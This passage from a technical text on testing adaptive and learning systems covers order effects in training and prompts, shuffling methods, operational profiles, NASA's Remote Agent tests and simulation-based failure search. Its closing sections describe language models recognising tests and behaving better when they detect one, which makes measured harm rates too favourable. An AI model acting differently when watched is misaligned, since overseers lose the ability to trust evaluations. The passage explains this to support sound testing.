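The choice of learner also limits what the six curves show. The decision-tree learner processes its training examples all at once, so shuffling affected the results only by changing which examples arrived early. A controller that updates its weights after every reading is sensitive to the order of the readings within a training set as well. Each run also started with an untrained learner, whereas a controller has already learned to fly with a working flap by the time the flap freezes. An engineer with recordings of such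 a failure could train the controller on normal flight first and then shuffle only the later readings, though this too would assume that their order was accidental.

A flat curve means only that more data of the same kind would not help. Menzies and Pecheur cite a decision tree by Srinivasan and Fisher that predicted how much effort software projects would take. Its predictions correlated with actual effort at 0.82 on the training data, but below 0.25 on data from another project.

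### Order effects in training

Neural networks usually learn in small steps, so the order of the examples can change the result even when the examples stay the same. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues measured this effect in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020). They fine-tuned BERT, a language model with 340 million weights, which means they trained the existing model further on a smaller data set for a particular task. On each of three small data sets, they combined 25 data orders with 25 sets of initial weights for the final layer, for 625 runs per data set. On a larger data set of 67,000 examples, they used 15 of each, which brought the total to 2,100 runs.

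On the small data sets (2,500 to 8,600 examples), the scores had standard deviations of 0.061, 0.069 and 0.101 on scales where a perfect score is 1. Some runs did little better than always giving the most frequent answer. On the large data set, the standard deviation was only 0.0028.

Data order and initial weights contributed about equally to the variation, but most of it came from particular combinations of the two. Fixing one of them reduced the standard deviation from 0.101 to between 0.090 and 0.095, whereas it would have fallen to about 0.07 if their effects had been separate. A tester who replays data to an adaptive system should therefore start it from the weights it will have in use, because an order that is harmless from one starting point may be harmful from another.

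The same pattern appeared five years later in a model trained from scratch. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five models of 300 million weights under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0072 when only the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed and 0.0082 when both did. Five runs are too few to tell the first two figures apart. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) traced which kinds of text contribute most at each stage of training. The broad pattern survived changes of order and of initial weights in models of 160 million weights, though order may have made somewhat more difference. One model of 410 million weights, trained with another random seed, failed to learn properly. (The seed is the number that starts a program's random choices.)

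Even modest variation between training runs can exceed the differences that researchers want to measure. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a competition entry whose developers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights once on each of four amounts of data. The error score fell from 0.049 to 0.035, which suggested that more data helped. When they retrained with three new seeds, the average error for every amount was between 0.0397 and 0.0407. One step of the original improvement had passed a significance test, but that test accounted only for variation from the choice of test items. In effect, the first experiment was a sequence study with M = 1. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variation between training runs was also large, about twice the sampling error that researchers usually report.

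Safety measurements vary too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning made every model tested more harmful, by an amount that depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, a model with about a billion weights scored 0.73 for harmfulness with one seed and 0.82 with another, after training on the same data with otherwise identical settings.

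Repeating a run with new seeds doesn't guarantee new data orders. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) discloses that its seed never reached the data-shuffling code, so all three runs in each group used the same order. One line of code could have fixed this. Other published error bars may also leave out variation from data order without anyone having noticed.

### Order effects in prompts

The order of the examples in a language model's prompt can also affect its accuracy. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of four labelled examples with GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. When the task was to judge whether a film review was positive, some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%, no better than guessing. Adding examples raised accuracy, but it still varied widely between orders.

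Orders that hurt one model's performance did not reliably hurt another's. One order scored 88.7% with a 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 and 51.6% with the 0.8-billion version. Between GPT-3 models of 2.7 and 175 billion weights, the rank correlation of the 24 scores was only 0.05.

The effect of order now seems smaller on simple classification. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) found a standard deviation across orders of about 11% of the mean loss and treated it as minor. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) tried five random orders and also found little variation on classification with many examples. But on reasoning tasks, where the examples included worked reasoning, the variation grew with the number of examples.

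The evidence on difficult tasks is mixed. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) found that the order of examples rarely changed whether recent frontier models solved a mathematics problem. This is hard to reconcile with the growing variation in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, though the two papers used different models and prompts. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* also reordered descriptions of software tools that a model had to choose from. When requests were clear, the order changed the answer in none of 200 cases. On a harder set, it changed the answer in 51.7% of cases for one model and 55.0% for another.

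Specially chosen orders can still do far more damage than this. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) tested models on inputs that contain many items, and placed the items with the most common label at the start, in the middle or at the end. Every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between its best and worst arrangement. The gap was around 90 points for Gemma 4 26B A4B and Llama 4 Maverick. Most models did best with these items at the start, and over half did worst with them in the middle.

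Random shuffles would rarely produce such arrangements. If 12 of 20 items have the majority label, a random order puts all 12 first on average once in 125,970 shuffles. The small variation in the classification studies therefore doesn't rule out a rare order that makes the model fail.

### Order effects in continual learning

In continual learning, a tester can try every order if there are only a few tasks. *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?* (2026) tested all 24 orders of four motion-forecasting tasks. Order accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation in both the error on the current task and the effect of later learning on earlier tasks. The choice of first task accounted for 90% to 99% of this order effect. Starting with the smallest task gave a poor first fit, which worsened both measures. The order of the remaining tasks had an effect about as large as the ordinary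 variation between training runs. Four well-chosen orders, each starting with a different task, might therefore have revealed most of the effect, but only testing all 24 could establish that.

Order can also change which method looks best. *Bisecle* (2025) presents a method for learning video tasks in sequence and compares it with an older one, LLaMA-Adapter, on four task orders. The new method's forgetting score was about half of LLaMA-Adapter's in the first order (2.87 against 5.55), but higher than LLaMA-Adapter's in two of the others. LLaMA-Adapter's score ranged from 5.55 to 12.85 across the four orders.

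*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 8 billion weights on four data sets in different orders, then measured how often attacks made it comply with harmful requests. When training examples were selected at random, attacks succeeded 7.8% of the time after one order and 15.5% after another. With EWC, an older method meant to prevent forgetting, the rates were 15.5% and 12.8%, so the ranking of the two methods reversed. With the paper's own method, the rates were 1.0% and 0.8%.

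Some other recent methods also appear to reduce the effect. *On Token's Dilemma* (2026) reports consistently low forgetting across three orders of eight tasks. *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026) found that forgetting varied substantially with order in existing architectures but much less in the one it proposes. Both results come from the methods' developers. *CL$^2$GEC* (2025), a test of grammar correction in Chinese academic writing, found that the effect of order depended on both the model and the learning method.

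Testing three orders of eight tasks covers only a small sample of the 40,320 possible orders, and the three may resemble one another. *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026) tests every method on three orders that all end with the same programming task, Py150. The model learns nothing after Py150, so these tests can't measure how much of that task it would forget. All three orders also place two related arithmetic tasks next to each other.

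### What shuffling destroys

The main objection to these experiments is that shuffling removes trends, seasonal patterns and the dependence between neighbouring readings, so the learner may look better or worse than it would in use.

For example, a machine might have two equally common states and a 5% chance of switching between them at each reading. A learner that always predicts the previous state is right 95% of the time, but only about half the time once the readings are shuffled. *Pitfalls in Benchmarking Data Stream Classification and How to Avoid Them* (Bifet et al., 2013) proposes a performance measure that accounts for this dependence between readings.

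A trend has the opposite effect, as it did with the drifting sensor earlier. Suppose a furnace warms by one degree a day for 100 days. In a shuffled record, most of the 20 test days lie within a degree or two of a training day, so a learner that copies the nearest known case does well. In the true order, the test days are the last 20, and they are all hotter than any training day, by up to 20 degrees.

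#### Shuffling in blocks

A tester can preserve short-term dependence by cutting the record into blocks and shuffling them without changing the order within each block. Harel, Crammer and colleagues (2014) suggest this for dependent data in *Concept Drift Detection Through Resampling*. They also suggest removing the first part of each block, which weakens the dependence between blocks that were originally adjacent.

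The block length affects which failures appear. The one-weight learner described earlier becomes unsafe when two readings of 10 arrive in a row, and its record of 20 readings has 10s at steps 5 and 16. Shuffling single readings puts the 10s next to each other in one order out of ten. With blocks of five, the first 10 ends one block and the second begins another, so they are adjacent in a quarter of the orders. With blocks of ten, they are never adjacent. If the tester removes the first reading of each five-reading block, the second 10 is lost and no order makes the learner unsafe.

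Longer blocks preserve more of the dependence between frames but leave fewer orders to try. A record of 200 frames in blocks of 20 has ten blocks to rearrange. Reordering still destroys any trend or seasonal pattern longer than a block, and a join between blocks can create a jump that could not happen in reality, such as an aircraft losing half its speed between two frames. When a reordered sequence causes a failure, engineers need to check that the sequence is physically possible before they redesign the learner.

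#### Testing each item before learning from it

Another response is to keep the data in its true order, as test-then-train (or prequential) evaluation does. For each new item, the learner predicts the answer, the tester records the error, and only then does the learner train on the item. The learner therefore never has access to future items. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2012), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, argue that cross-validation does not apply to continuous streams because both the data and the model change over time.

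The simplest summary is the average error since the start, but old results soon dominate it. If a learner has a 20% error rate for 32,000 items and then a 50% error rate for the next 1,000, the overall average rises only to about 21%. Gama and colleagues recommend an average that discounts old results, either by covering only a window of recent items or by applying a fading factor. With a fading factor of 0.997, a result loses 0.3% of its weight with each new item and keeps about 5% after 1,000 items.

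The experiments used artificial streams with a sudden change and a standard test for rising error. With the overall average, the test missed the change in seven of eight combinations of stream and learner. In the eighth, it raised the alarm after 19,698 items on average, against 836 with a fading factor of 0.997. Slower fading makes the estimate less noisy but delays the alarm, which took 1,766 items with a factor of 0.9993.

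Test-then-train evaluation needs the true answers for only some items, and these may arrive late, as when the learner forecasts tomorrow's temperature. A more serious limit for verification is that the evaluation follows only one history, so it can't show what would have happened if the data had arrived differently. A tester can also apply it to block-shuffled records and compare the results with those from the true order.

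#### Comparing the true order with shuffles

Harel and colleagues turn such a comparison into a test for drift, a change over time that makes the learner's predictions worse. They train the learner on the earlier part of a stream and measure its error on the next window of data. Then they pool the two parts, repeatedly split them at random into sets of the same sizes, and train and test a new model on each split. If order makes no difference, the error in the true order should be similar to those from the random splits. If the data have changed, the true order gives a larger error because its training set contains none of the new data, while the random training sets contain some.

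With 100 random splits and a significance level of 1%, the method raises an alarm only if the true order gives a larger error than every random split. Unlike a detector that examines only the inputs, it ignores changes that don't affect the learner's predictions, such as damage to a sensor that the learner hardly uses.

Harel and colleagues tested the method on a stream of newsgroup documents in which an imaginary user's preferences changed ten times. The method found 95% of the changes, and 92% of its alarms were correct. None of three older methods found more than 70% of the changes or was correct in more than 51% of its alarms. The benefit for the learner was smaller. Retraining after each alarm gave an error rate of 19%, compared with 20% for a learner that always used the latest 500 documents and 38% for one that trained on everything.

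The experiment favoured the method because the researchers had put the documents in random order before adding the changes. In a natural stream, ordinary dependence between neighbouring readings could look like drift. Comparing the recorded order with shuffles is still a useful check on a sequence study. If the recorded order gives worse results than nearly all the shuffles, the shuffled curves probably give too optimistic a forecast.

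### The cost of retraining

The 380 models in a 20-by-20 study learn from half the data on average. If training time grows in proportion to the data, the study takes as long as 190 full training runs, while a 10-by-10 study takes as long as 90. A learner that updates after each example takes less time to study, because the tester can pause it at every training size and needs only one pass through the data per shuffle. The drift test of Harel and colleagues takes more computation. With the 500 splits they used for the newsgroup documents, each new window of data requires 501 trained models, although many computers can share the work.

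Retraining a model for each shuffle is practical for a small decision tree but prohibitive for a large language model. If one training run occupies all of a developer's computers for two months, 20 shuffles would take more than three years. Even fine-tuning is expensive enough that comparisons across several seeds are rare, according to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which uses three. Reordering a prompt requires no training, but Lu and colleagues still cut their experiment from 120 runs to 24 for the largest GPT-3 model because of the price.

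Researchers therefore shuffle only the stages that need less computation, such as fine-tuning and prompts, or try a handful of orders. Three random orders have a 95% chance of including a harmful one only if at least 63% of all orders are harmful. Dodge and colleagues found that they could often recognise the worse runs early and save computing time by stopping them. A verifier looking for failures would instead spend the remaining time on those runs.

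Others study small models, such as those with 160 million and 300 million weights, in place of large ones. This can show whether order matters and roughly how the variation it causes compares with the variation from initial weights. If the near-zero correlation between the two sizes of GPT-3 also holds for training, experiments on small models are much less likely to identify which orders would harm the large model.

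## Simulation experiments on generated inputs

A simulator can supply inputs that are missing from a recording and respond to the learner's commands, but someone has to specify what it produces and how often. Menzies and Pecheur allow this specification to come from current data or from known distributions in the environment, though they give no example of a known distribution.

### Two sources for a distribution

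Suppose engineers have recorded 50 gusts, whose speeds have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 metres per second. A generator that draws from those 50 values never produces a gust stronger than the strongest recorded. A normal (bell-shaped) curve fitted to the data can produce stronger gusts, but one above 10 metres per second occurs only about three times in ten million. A Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails, can have the same mean and standard deviation yet produce such a gust about four times in 10,000, or roughly 1,500 times as often. Fifty gusts may be too few to show which curve is right, so the rate of dangerous gusts in the simulation would depend mainly on which curve the engineers chose.

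Realistic combinations of variables are harder to generate than realistic values of a single variable. A generator that draws fuel load and total weight separately will sometimes produce a very heavy aircraft with full tanks, which is possible, but it will also sometimes produce an aircraft that weighs less than its own fuel. If the learner fails on the impossible aircraft, that is not evidence that it would fail on real inputs. Fitting the variables jointly avoids this problem but takes far more data.

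Engineers can also use knowledge of the environment to set how often events occur in the generated data. If a part fails once in 100,000 hours of operation, the generator should make it fail in about one ten-hour flight out of 10,000. That failure rate comes from other aircraft, so the engineers have to assume that their own aircraft is similar.

Often this knowledge gives only the range of possible values. *Active Sampling-Based Binary Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an aircraft's mass and centre of gravity. Engineers don't know the exact values during a flight, but they can work out the possible range beforehand. Simulations can then show which values in that range lead to failure, but calculating the probability of failure also requires an estimate of how often each value occurs.

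### From profile to score

An operational profile supplies those frequencies. In a made-up example, 90% of flights are calm, 9% are gusty, and a flap freezes in the remaining 1%. The profile also needs distributions for finer details, such as how strong the gusts are and when the flap freezes.

The tester draws a flight from the profile and starts the learner with the weights it will have in service. At each step the simulator calculates the aircraft's next state from the controller's latest command, and the learner updates its weights from the result. The run therefore includes the feedback that a fixed file of inputs leaves out.

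A computer can score thousands of runs only if the requirement is exact. Quindlen and colleagues use temporal logic, a notation for stating that a condition must hold throughout an interval, at some point within it, or until something else happens. For example, "the controller must adapt fast enough" could become "from 5 to 60 seconds after the flap freezes, the bank angle stays within 10 degrees of the pilot's command". Each run scores 1 if it meets the requirement and −1 if it doesn't. This score discards the margin, so a run in which the bank angle strayed 9.9 degrees from the command counts the same as one in which it never strayed more than 2. Quindlen and colleagues mention a continuous score that keeps the margin but is not available for every system.

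With the profile above, 1,000 runs include about ten flights with a frozen flap. If the controller loses the aircraft in 5% of such flights, the tester has only a 40% chance of seeing a loss. One way to correct this is to invert the profile by drawing each kind of flight in proportion to one divided by its probability, which gives about 891 flights with a frozen flap, 99 gusty flights and 10 calm ones. The tester would then expect about 45 losses with a frozen flap.

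The inverted sample gives a poor estimate of the overall failure rate, even after the tester weights the results by the original probabilities. After ten calm flights without a failure, the failure rate in calm weather could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence), and calm weather makes up nine tenths of real use. A tester who wants to find rare failures and also estimate the overall rate therefore needs the original sample as well as the inverted one.

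Menzies and Pecheur also note that a tester can control a program's external inputs but usually not its internal choices, such as the order in which parallel tasks run, so the same test can give different results when repeated. For a learner that makes random choices, the tester should repeat each simulated flight with several random seeds.

### When errors in the profile fade

Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella (1996), in *Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational profile errors vs testing accuracy*, examined how errors in the operational profile affect reliability predictions. They studied software whose faults they knew in advance, so they could measure its true reliability and compare it with the predictions of several reliability growth models. They repeated the comparison with different profiles, which according to Menzies and Pecheur were the original and three others with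 progressively more errors. The errors clearly affected the results after a small number of tests. Beyond 100 tests the results converged, and by 1,000 the effect was negligible.

This is compatible with the earlier result that more runs can't remove a generator's error. That result concerns a program that stays the same while it passes n runs and then goes into use under another distribution. Reliability growth comes from improving the program through repeated cycles of testing, repair and retesting, as the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) describes.

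Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, shows why repairing faults makes the operational profile less important. Suppose a fault causes failure in a fraction λ of tests and the programmers remove it as soon as it does. The chance that it survives T tests and then causes a failure in the next one is λ(1 − λ)^T. This chance is tiny when λ is large, because the programmers have almost certainly found the fault already, and when λ is very small, because the fault rarely causes a failure. It is highest when λ = 1/(T + 1), where it is still below 1/(eT), with e about 2.718. A program that starts with N faults therefore fails in the next test with probability below N/(eT).

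This limit is the same for every profile, as long as the software continues to be used with the profile it was tested with. For a program with 28 faults, it is about 10% after 100 tests and 1% after 1,000. Two profiles may give different failure rates at the start, but both rates have to end up under the same falling limit. This probably explains much of the convergence in the experiment by Pasquini and colleagues. Their summary is more cautious than a threshold of 1,000 tests. They concluded that errors in the profile did not heavily affect the accuracy of the predictions, and that the size of the effect depended on how accurately the software had been tested.

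A fault that the test profile never triggers has λ = 0 during testing, so no number of tests will reveal it. As the earlier result implies, running more tests doesn't make up for inputs the generator omits.

#### Changing the profile after the tests

Bishop also calculated how a change of profile can affect the limit. He assumed that each fault is in one stretch of code, that it causes failures in proportion to how often that code runs, and that every line is equally likely to contain a fault. For each stretch, he divided its execution rate in use by its execution rate in testing. The average of these ratios, weighted by the length of each stretch, is the factor by which the limit changes.

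Suppose a program has a main section and two branches, each of ten lines. If 99% of the tests go down one branch but real use splits equally, the other branch runs 50 times as often in real use as in the tests. The ratios of real use to test use for the three sections are 1, about 0.5 and 50, so the limit rises by a factor of about 17. If the tests split equally and 99% of real use goes down one branch, the limit doesn't change.

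Bishop applied the method to a program that calculates the power of a nuclear reactor and decides whether to shut it down. He ran 10,000 program cycles with each of three input distributions: one spread evenly over the range, one concentrated at the centre and one at the extremes. The table gives the factor for each combination.

| Inputs in testing | Even inputs in use | Extreme inputs in use | Central inputs in use |
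|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.90 |
| Extreme | 3.20 | 1.00 | 6.17 |
| Central | 114.86 | 345.97 | 1.00 |

Central inputs are what a generator would produce if engineers fitted a normal curve to ordinary operation. Of the 140 stretches of code that could run, six never ran under these inputs, largely because the program checks for unusual values at the ends of the range. With the program's 12 known faults, the limit on the failure probability after 10,000 tests is about one failure in 2,300 runs, and multiplying it by 346 raises it to about one in 6.5. Bishop used the measured failure rates of the 12 faults to calculate the effect of moving from central to even inputs, and found that the failure probability rose greatly but stayed within the predicted limit.

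A mild bias towards extreme inputs gave the most robust tests. The limit could rise by a factor of at most 5.0 under any later profile, compared with 6.6 for evenly spread inputs and 1,059 for central ones. This supports drawing some tests from an inverted profile, although Bishop did not think such tests should replace realistic ones.

He also tested PREPRO, the program from the experiment by Pasquini and colleagues, which calculates the performance of antenna arrays for the European Space Agency. Switching between two profiles changed its limit by a factor of only 1.1 in one direction and 3.8 in the other. PREPRO may simply be relatively insensitive to mistakes about the profile.

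Neither result transfers easily to an adaptive system. A programmer's repair normally stays in place, but a learner can lose a correct response as later data arrive. Bishop's ratios also depend on different inputs running different code. A typical neural network runs the same code on every input, so all the ratios would be 1 however much the profile changed, and the method would not detect the danger. Menzies and Pecheur assume that complex AI software would need exponentially more tests to compensate for errors in the profile. They do not measure this, but they show how few tests one large project was able to run.

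### Testing the Remote Agent

The Remote Agent was software that controlled NASA's Deep Space One probe for about two days in May 1999. It planned the spacecraft's actions from a list of goals and a model that engineers had written, and it was not designed to revise that model from experience in flight. Its history therefore gives no evidence about adaptation, but it does show what happens when a system has billions of possible inputs and realistic simulations are scarce.

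Menzies and Pecheur list about 611 documented tests before launch:

| Test rig | Speed compared with real time | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| No flight hardware, some flight software | 35 times | 269 |
| No flight hardware, some flight software | 7 times | about 300 |
| No flight hardware, some flight software | the same | about 20 |
| No flight hardware, all flight software | the same | 10 |
| Spare flight hardware, all flight software | the same | 11 |
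| The spacecraft itself | the same | 1 |

Testers ran about 93% of the tests on the two fastest rigs, and only 12 tests involved flight hardware. A two-day mission takes less than an hour and a half at 35 times real speed, but it takes two days on a realistic rig, which the testers also had to share with other teams.

A simulator that is too crude to give a failure probability can evidently still expose many faults. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that tests on the simpler rigs led the team to find and fix 100 to 200 bugs in 18 months. Two dress rehearsals with mission control then revealed only minor problems.

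#### Choosing 289 cases

In *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000) describe how they tested the part of Remote Agent that produced the plans. They reduced its inputs to 20 parameters, such as the start time, the state of the camera and the duration of turns, and chose a few values of each. Even three values per parameter would give 3.5 billion combinations.

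The experiments used pairwise selection, which guarantees that every value of one parameter occurs at least once with every value of every other parameter. With 20 parameters of three values each, there are 1,710 pairs of values to cover, and a single test covers 190 of them. The number of tests needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so a few hundred tests can cover a system with 80 parameters or more.

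A pairwise case usually differs from the normal mission in many ways, which makes a failure hard to explain. The team therefore added cases that each changed one parameter of a mission known to work. The two sets had 126 and 119 cases and made up most of the 289 the team ran. The single-change cases revealed 104 bugs, the pairwise cases 25 and other tests 64. The pairwise cases were probably better at finding bugs than these counts suggest, because the team first tried to explain their failures by bugs it had already found with single-change cases.

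The choice of values was the weaker part. Smith and colleagues picked them by intuition, or used a high, a middle and a low value when they had no intuition. One bug they found by luck depended on the exact values of three quantities: the time needed to start the engine, the time until the next navigation images, and the length of the turn towards the first asteroid. If such a bug appears only when each quantity lies within a particular tenth of its range, a random case has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering it. A pairwise set never triggers it if none of the chosen values lies in the right tenth.

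The profile also turned out to be wrong. The team had concentrated on variations of two planned missions, lasting 12 hours and six days. Shortly before the flight, the mission had to be cut from six days to two for operational reasons, and five of its goals were dropped. The new version exposed no new bugs, which Smith and colleagues regard as fortunate because there would have been little time to fix any. The planner then showed no faults in flight, but the team still had no objective measure of its reliability.

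#### The deadlock

The executive, the part of the Remote Agent that carried out the plans, did fail. It took control on the morning of 17 May, and about 20 hours later the team noticed that it had failed to execute a command. Two of its parallel tasks had deadlocked, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send.

Havelund and colleagues explain the underlying pattern with a similar error elsewhere in the executive. A background task checks whether anything has changed since its last inspection. If not, it goes to sleep until the next signal. But if a signal arrives after the check and before the task falls asleep, the task misses it and keeps waiting. The fix is to make checking and going to sleep a single step that no other task can interrupt.

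More than 300 hours of system tests on the ground had not triggered the deadlock. Muscettola told the journalist McHale that the team had run the program about 3,000 times before the flight without seeing it. This figure is much higher than 611, perhaps because it includes undocumented runs. By the 3/n rule, 300 hours without a deadlock are compatible with a rate of up to about one deadlock per 100 hours. At that rate, the chance of a deadlock within 24 hours is about 21%, so bad luck is a possible explanation. Havelund and colleagues offer another explanation, that the testers had not anticipated the conditions in which the deadlock occurred.

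Choosing better values for the planner's 20 parameters would not have helped, because none of them described the order in which the executive's tasks ran. Havelund and colleagues had already found the same kind of error in another part of the executive in 1997, by writing a simplified model of that part and running a model checker, a program that explores every possible order of steps. Writing the model took about 12 person-weeks and checking it took one. An adaptive controller that learns in one task and flies the aircraft in another could have the same weakness, so a tester simulating it has to include the timing of the tasks in the generated inputs.

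### Steering the samples towards failures

In random sampling, most runs test conditions that are plainly safe or plainly unsafe. Quindlen and colleagues instead use the results so far to choose the next simulation. Their method applies to systems with a few uncertain quantities, written as a list of numbers θ. The quantities stay constant during a run, and the system is deterministic, so each θ is either safe or unsafe. They aim to find the boundary between safe and unsafe values with as few simulations as possible.

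They begin with 50 simulations and train a support vector machine on the results. This is a classifier that judges a new point by its similarity to some of the labelled ones:

H(θ) = Σ αⱼ yⱼ exp(−‖θⱼ − θ‖² / γ²)

Here θⱼ is a simulated point, yⱼ is 1 if it was safe and −1 if not, αⱼ is a weight learned in training, and γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The classifier predicts "safe" when H(θ) is positive and "unsafe" when negative.

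The next simulation should change the classifier as much as possible. For a new point θ with label y, 1 − yH(θ) measures how strongly the point would push the classifier to change. The label is unknown before the simulation, so Quindlen and colleagues use the predicted label, which gives 1 − |H(θ)|. This is largest where H(θ) is closest to zero, which is where the classifier is least certain.

Retraining after every run is slow, but choosing ten points at once by this rule could produce nearly identical points. The batch version therefore adds a penalty for similarity to points already in the batch. The choice depends 70% on |H(θ)| and 30% on this penalty. A batch of ten can also run in parallel on ten processors.

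#### Three case studies

Quindlen and colleagues first tried the method on a standard mathematical oscillator that does not learn. Its starting position determines whether it settles down or diverges. An existing method, which proves safety with a simple quadratic function, wrongly classed nearly 12% of the 16,000 starting positions as unsafe. After 100 simulations, the classifier closely followed the true boundary between safe and unsafe positions.

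The second system was an adaptive controller that had to make a simple moving system follow a reference path while estimating two of that system's unknown properties. Theory guaranteed that the error would eventually shrink to zero but did not limit how large it might become before then. The requirement was therefore that the position stay within one unit of the reference for 40 seconds. The earlier proof method misclassified 35% of the safe conditions as unsafe. Using 250 simulations chosen from a grid of 36,400 conditions, the classifier mislabelled 2.58% of all conditions.

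About half of these errors were dangerous ones, in which the classifier labelled an unsafe condition safe. They made up 1.30% of all conditions. Quindlen and colleagues then retrained the classifier with a penalty five times as high for that kind of mistake. The dangerous errors fell to zero, but the total error rose to 9.50% because the classifier now rejected many safe conditions. They could confirm the zero only because they had simulated the entire grid for the comparison. On a separate test set of 250 conditions, the dangerous errors also fell from 2.80% to zero, but that result by itself would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.2%.

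The third study used a similar controller with a limit on the strength of its commands. Four quantities were uncertain: the two unknown properties, the starting position and the limit. The system had to reach three target ranges at set times. No proof method was available for this problem. The steered method chose 500 conditions from a grid of 1.285 million and ended with an average error of 5.17% over 100 repetitions. Random sampling with the same number of simulations gave 9.16%.

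#### What the error figures mean

These errors are shares of the grid, which counts every condition equally, so they are not probabilities of failure in use. A 5% error on the grid could mean many more errors in practice if most real flights take place near the boundary, or hardly any if few do. Estimating the probability of failure would require an operational profile to weight each condition by how often it occurs.

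Steering also makes cross-validation unreliable. Cross-validation estimates a classifier's error from its training data, so it needs no extra runs, but steering clusters the training points near the boundary, where mistakes are most likely. In the oscillator study, the estimated error rose as the true error fell. Quindlen and colleagues conclude that the tester needs a separate, random validation set. Measuring an error of 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 random runs, more than three times as many as the steered method used to find the boundary.

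The rule can also miss small pockets of failure. It sends simulations into unexplored regions, because H(θ) is close to zero far from every simulated point. But if an unsafe pocket is surrounded by safe points and much smaller than γ, the classifier labels it safe with high confidence, and the rule avoids simulating there. Adaptive systems may well have such pockets, where a particular combination of learning and disturbance causes failure.

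#### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing uses a program that searches over sequences of disturbances instead of fixed conditions, choosing each disturbance in turn. The score rewards failures and penalizes improbable disturbances, usually by adding the logarithm of each disturbance's probability. The sequence with the highest total score is therefore the most likely one that ends in failure.

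For the one-weight learner described earlier, a single reading of 20 causes a failure and has a probability of 0.001, which gives a penalty of 6.9. Two consecutive readings of 10 also cause a failure. Each has a probability of 0.1, so their total penalty is 4.6, and the search would prefer them. The method suits adaptive systems because it can choose early readings that change the learner in ways later readings can exploit. For the adaptive engine alarm, it could find the slow warming that raises the limit before the engine overheats.

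The search finds an example of a failure but doesn't give a failure rate. It may also miss failures, and its estimate of which failure is most likely is only as accurate as the profile that supplies the probabilities.

### Simulated users and learned worlds

Nobody can write equations that describe a chatbot's customers, but developers can have another language model play the user. A company that makes self-driving cars can train a model on recorded journeys to generate the next camera image in response to the car's steering. Both generators are themselves trained models. However realistic their output looks, its distribution comes mainly from current data and tends to have the same gaps.

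Errors accumulate in a closed loop. If a learned driving simulator has a 1% chance of an important error in each frame, independently of the others, only 37% of 100-frame runs, or ten seconds of driving at ten frames a second, are free of important errors. Once the simulated road no longer resembles a real one, the car's later behaviour is not evidence about real driving.

Simulated users can also distort learning by giving feedback that real users would not give. Suppose a booking assistant learns from corrections. The simulated users correct every mistake, but 30% of real customers leave instead. The assistant then learns more slowly in use than in the simulation, and it learns least from the most annoyed customers. Comparing typical messages from simulated and real users would not reveal this, because the missing corrections are messages that real customers never send.

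The tester can compare real and simulated conversations more systematically by training a classifier to tell them apart, using equal numbers of each, and measuring its accuracy on new ones. If the accuracy is a, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 2a − 1. An accuracy of 60% therefore proves a distance of at least 0.2, which is far too large for the simulator to support a claim of one failure in 1,000 conversations. But an accuracy of 50% doesn't prove that the distance is zero, because a better classifier might find a difference.

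Even with perfectly realistic users, a small test can miss behaviour that appears only among millions of conversations. Jones and co-authors (2025) proposed a way to forecast such rare behaviour in language models. For each test question, they estimate the probability that the model gives the unwanted kind of answer, even if it never does so in the test. They then extrapolate how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of questions. Suppose the largest probability is one in a million among 100 questions, one in 100,000 among 1,000 and one in 10,000 among 10,000. If the trend continues, a million questions will include one that produces the unwanted answer 1% of the time.

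This method gets more information from each question than counting failures does. It still assumes that the trend continues and that later questions come from the same distribution as the test questions. Users who share a successful trick would break the second assumption, and a model that keeps learning could break both.

### When a model recognises the test

A language model can also react to signs that it is being tested, such as a fictional company name or an unusually neat moral dilemma. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that awareness of being tested increased during one training run. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the results are too favourable even when the test covers all the right situations.

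Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in 1% of real conversations. In tests, it detects the simulation nine times out of ten and then always behaves well. The measured rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the real rate. Running more tests makes this estimate more precise but does not correct the error.

The bound of 3/n + d still holds, but test recognition changes which differences between simulated and real conversations matter. A tester might reasonably ignore a difference in a company name, because the name has no effect on a flight controller and would have little on most software. But that difference determines the result for a model that responds to such clues.

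Testers can remove obvious clues that the model is being tested, build tests from real conversations, or compare behaviour with and without a clue. If the developers can obtain a sample of real use, comparing its rate of harmful answers with the rate in tests would give more direct evidence. The results of these checks may not last if the system keeps learning, because a model that could not tell a test from real use in January may be able to by June. The rise during a training run shows that this ability can change while the tests stay the same.

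### The cost of a generator

Computing time is the easiest requirement to estimate. If one simulation takes a minute, the grid of 1.285 million conditions would take one computer about two and a half years. The 500 steered simulations would take a little over eight hours, and 1,800 more for validation would take 30 hours. Retraining the classifier takes additional time, which grows as the square of the number of simulated points.

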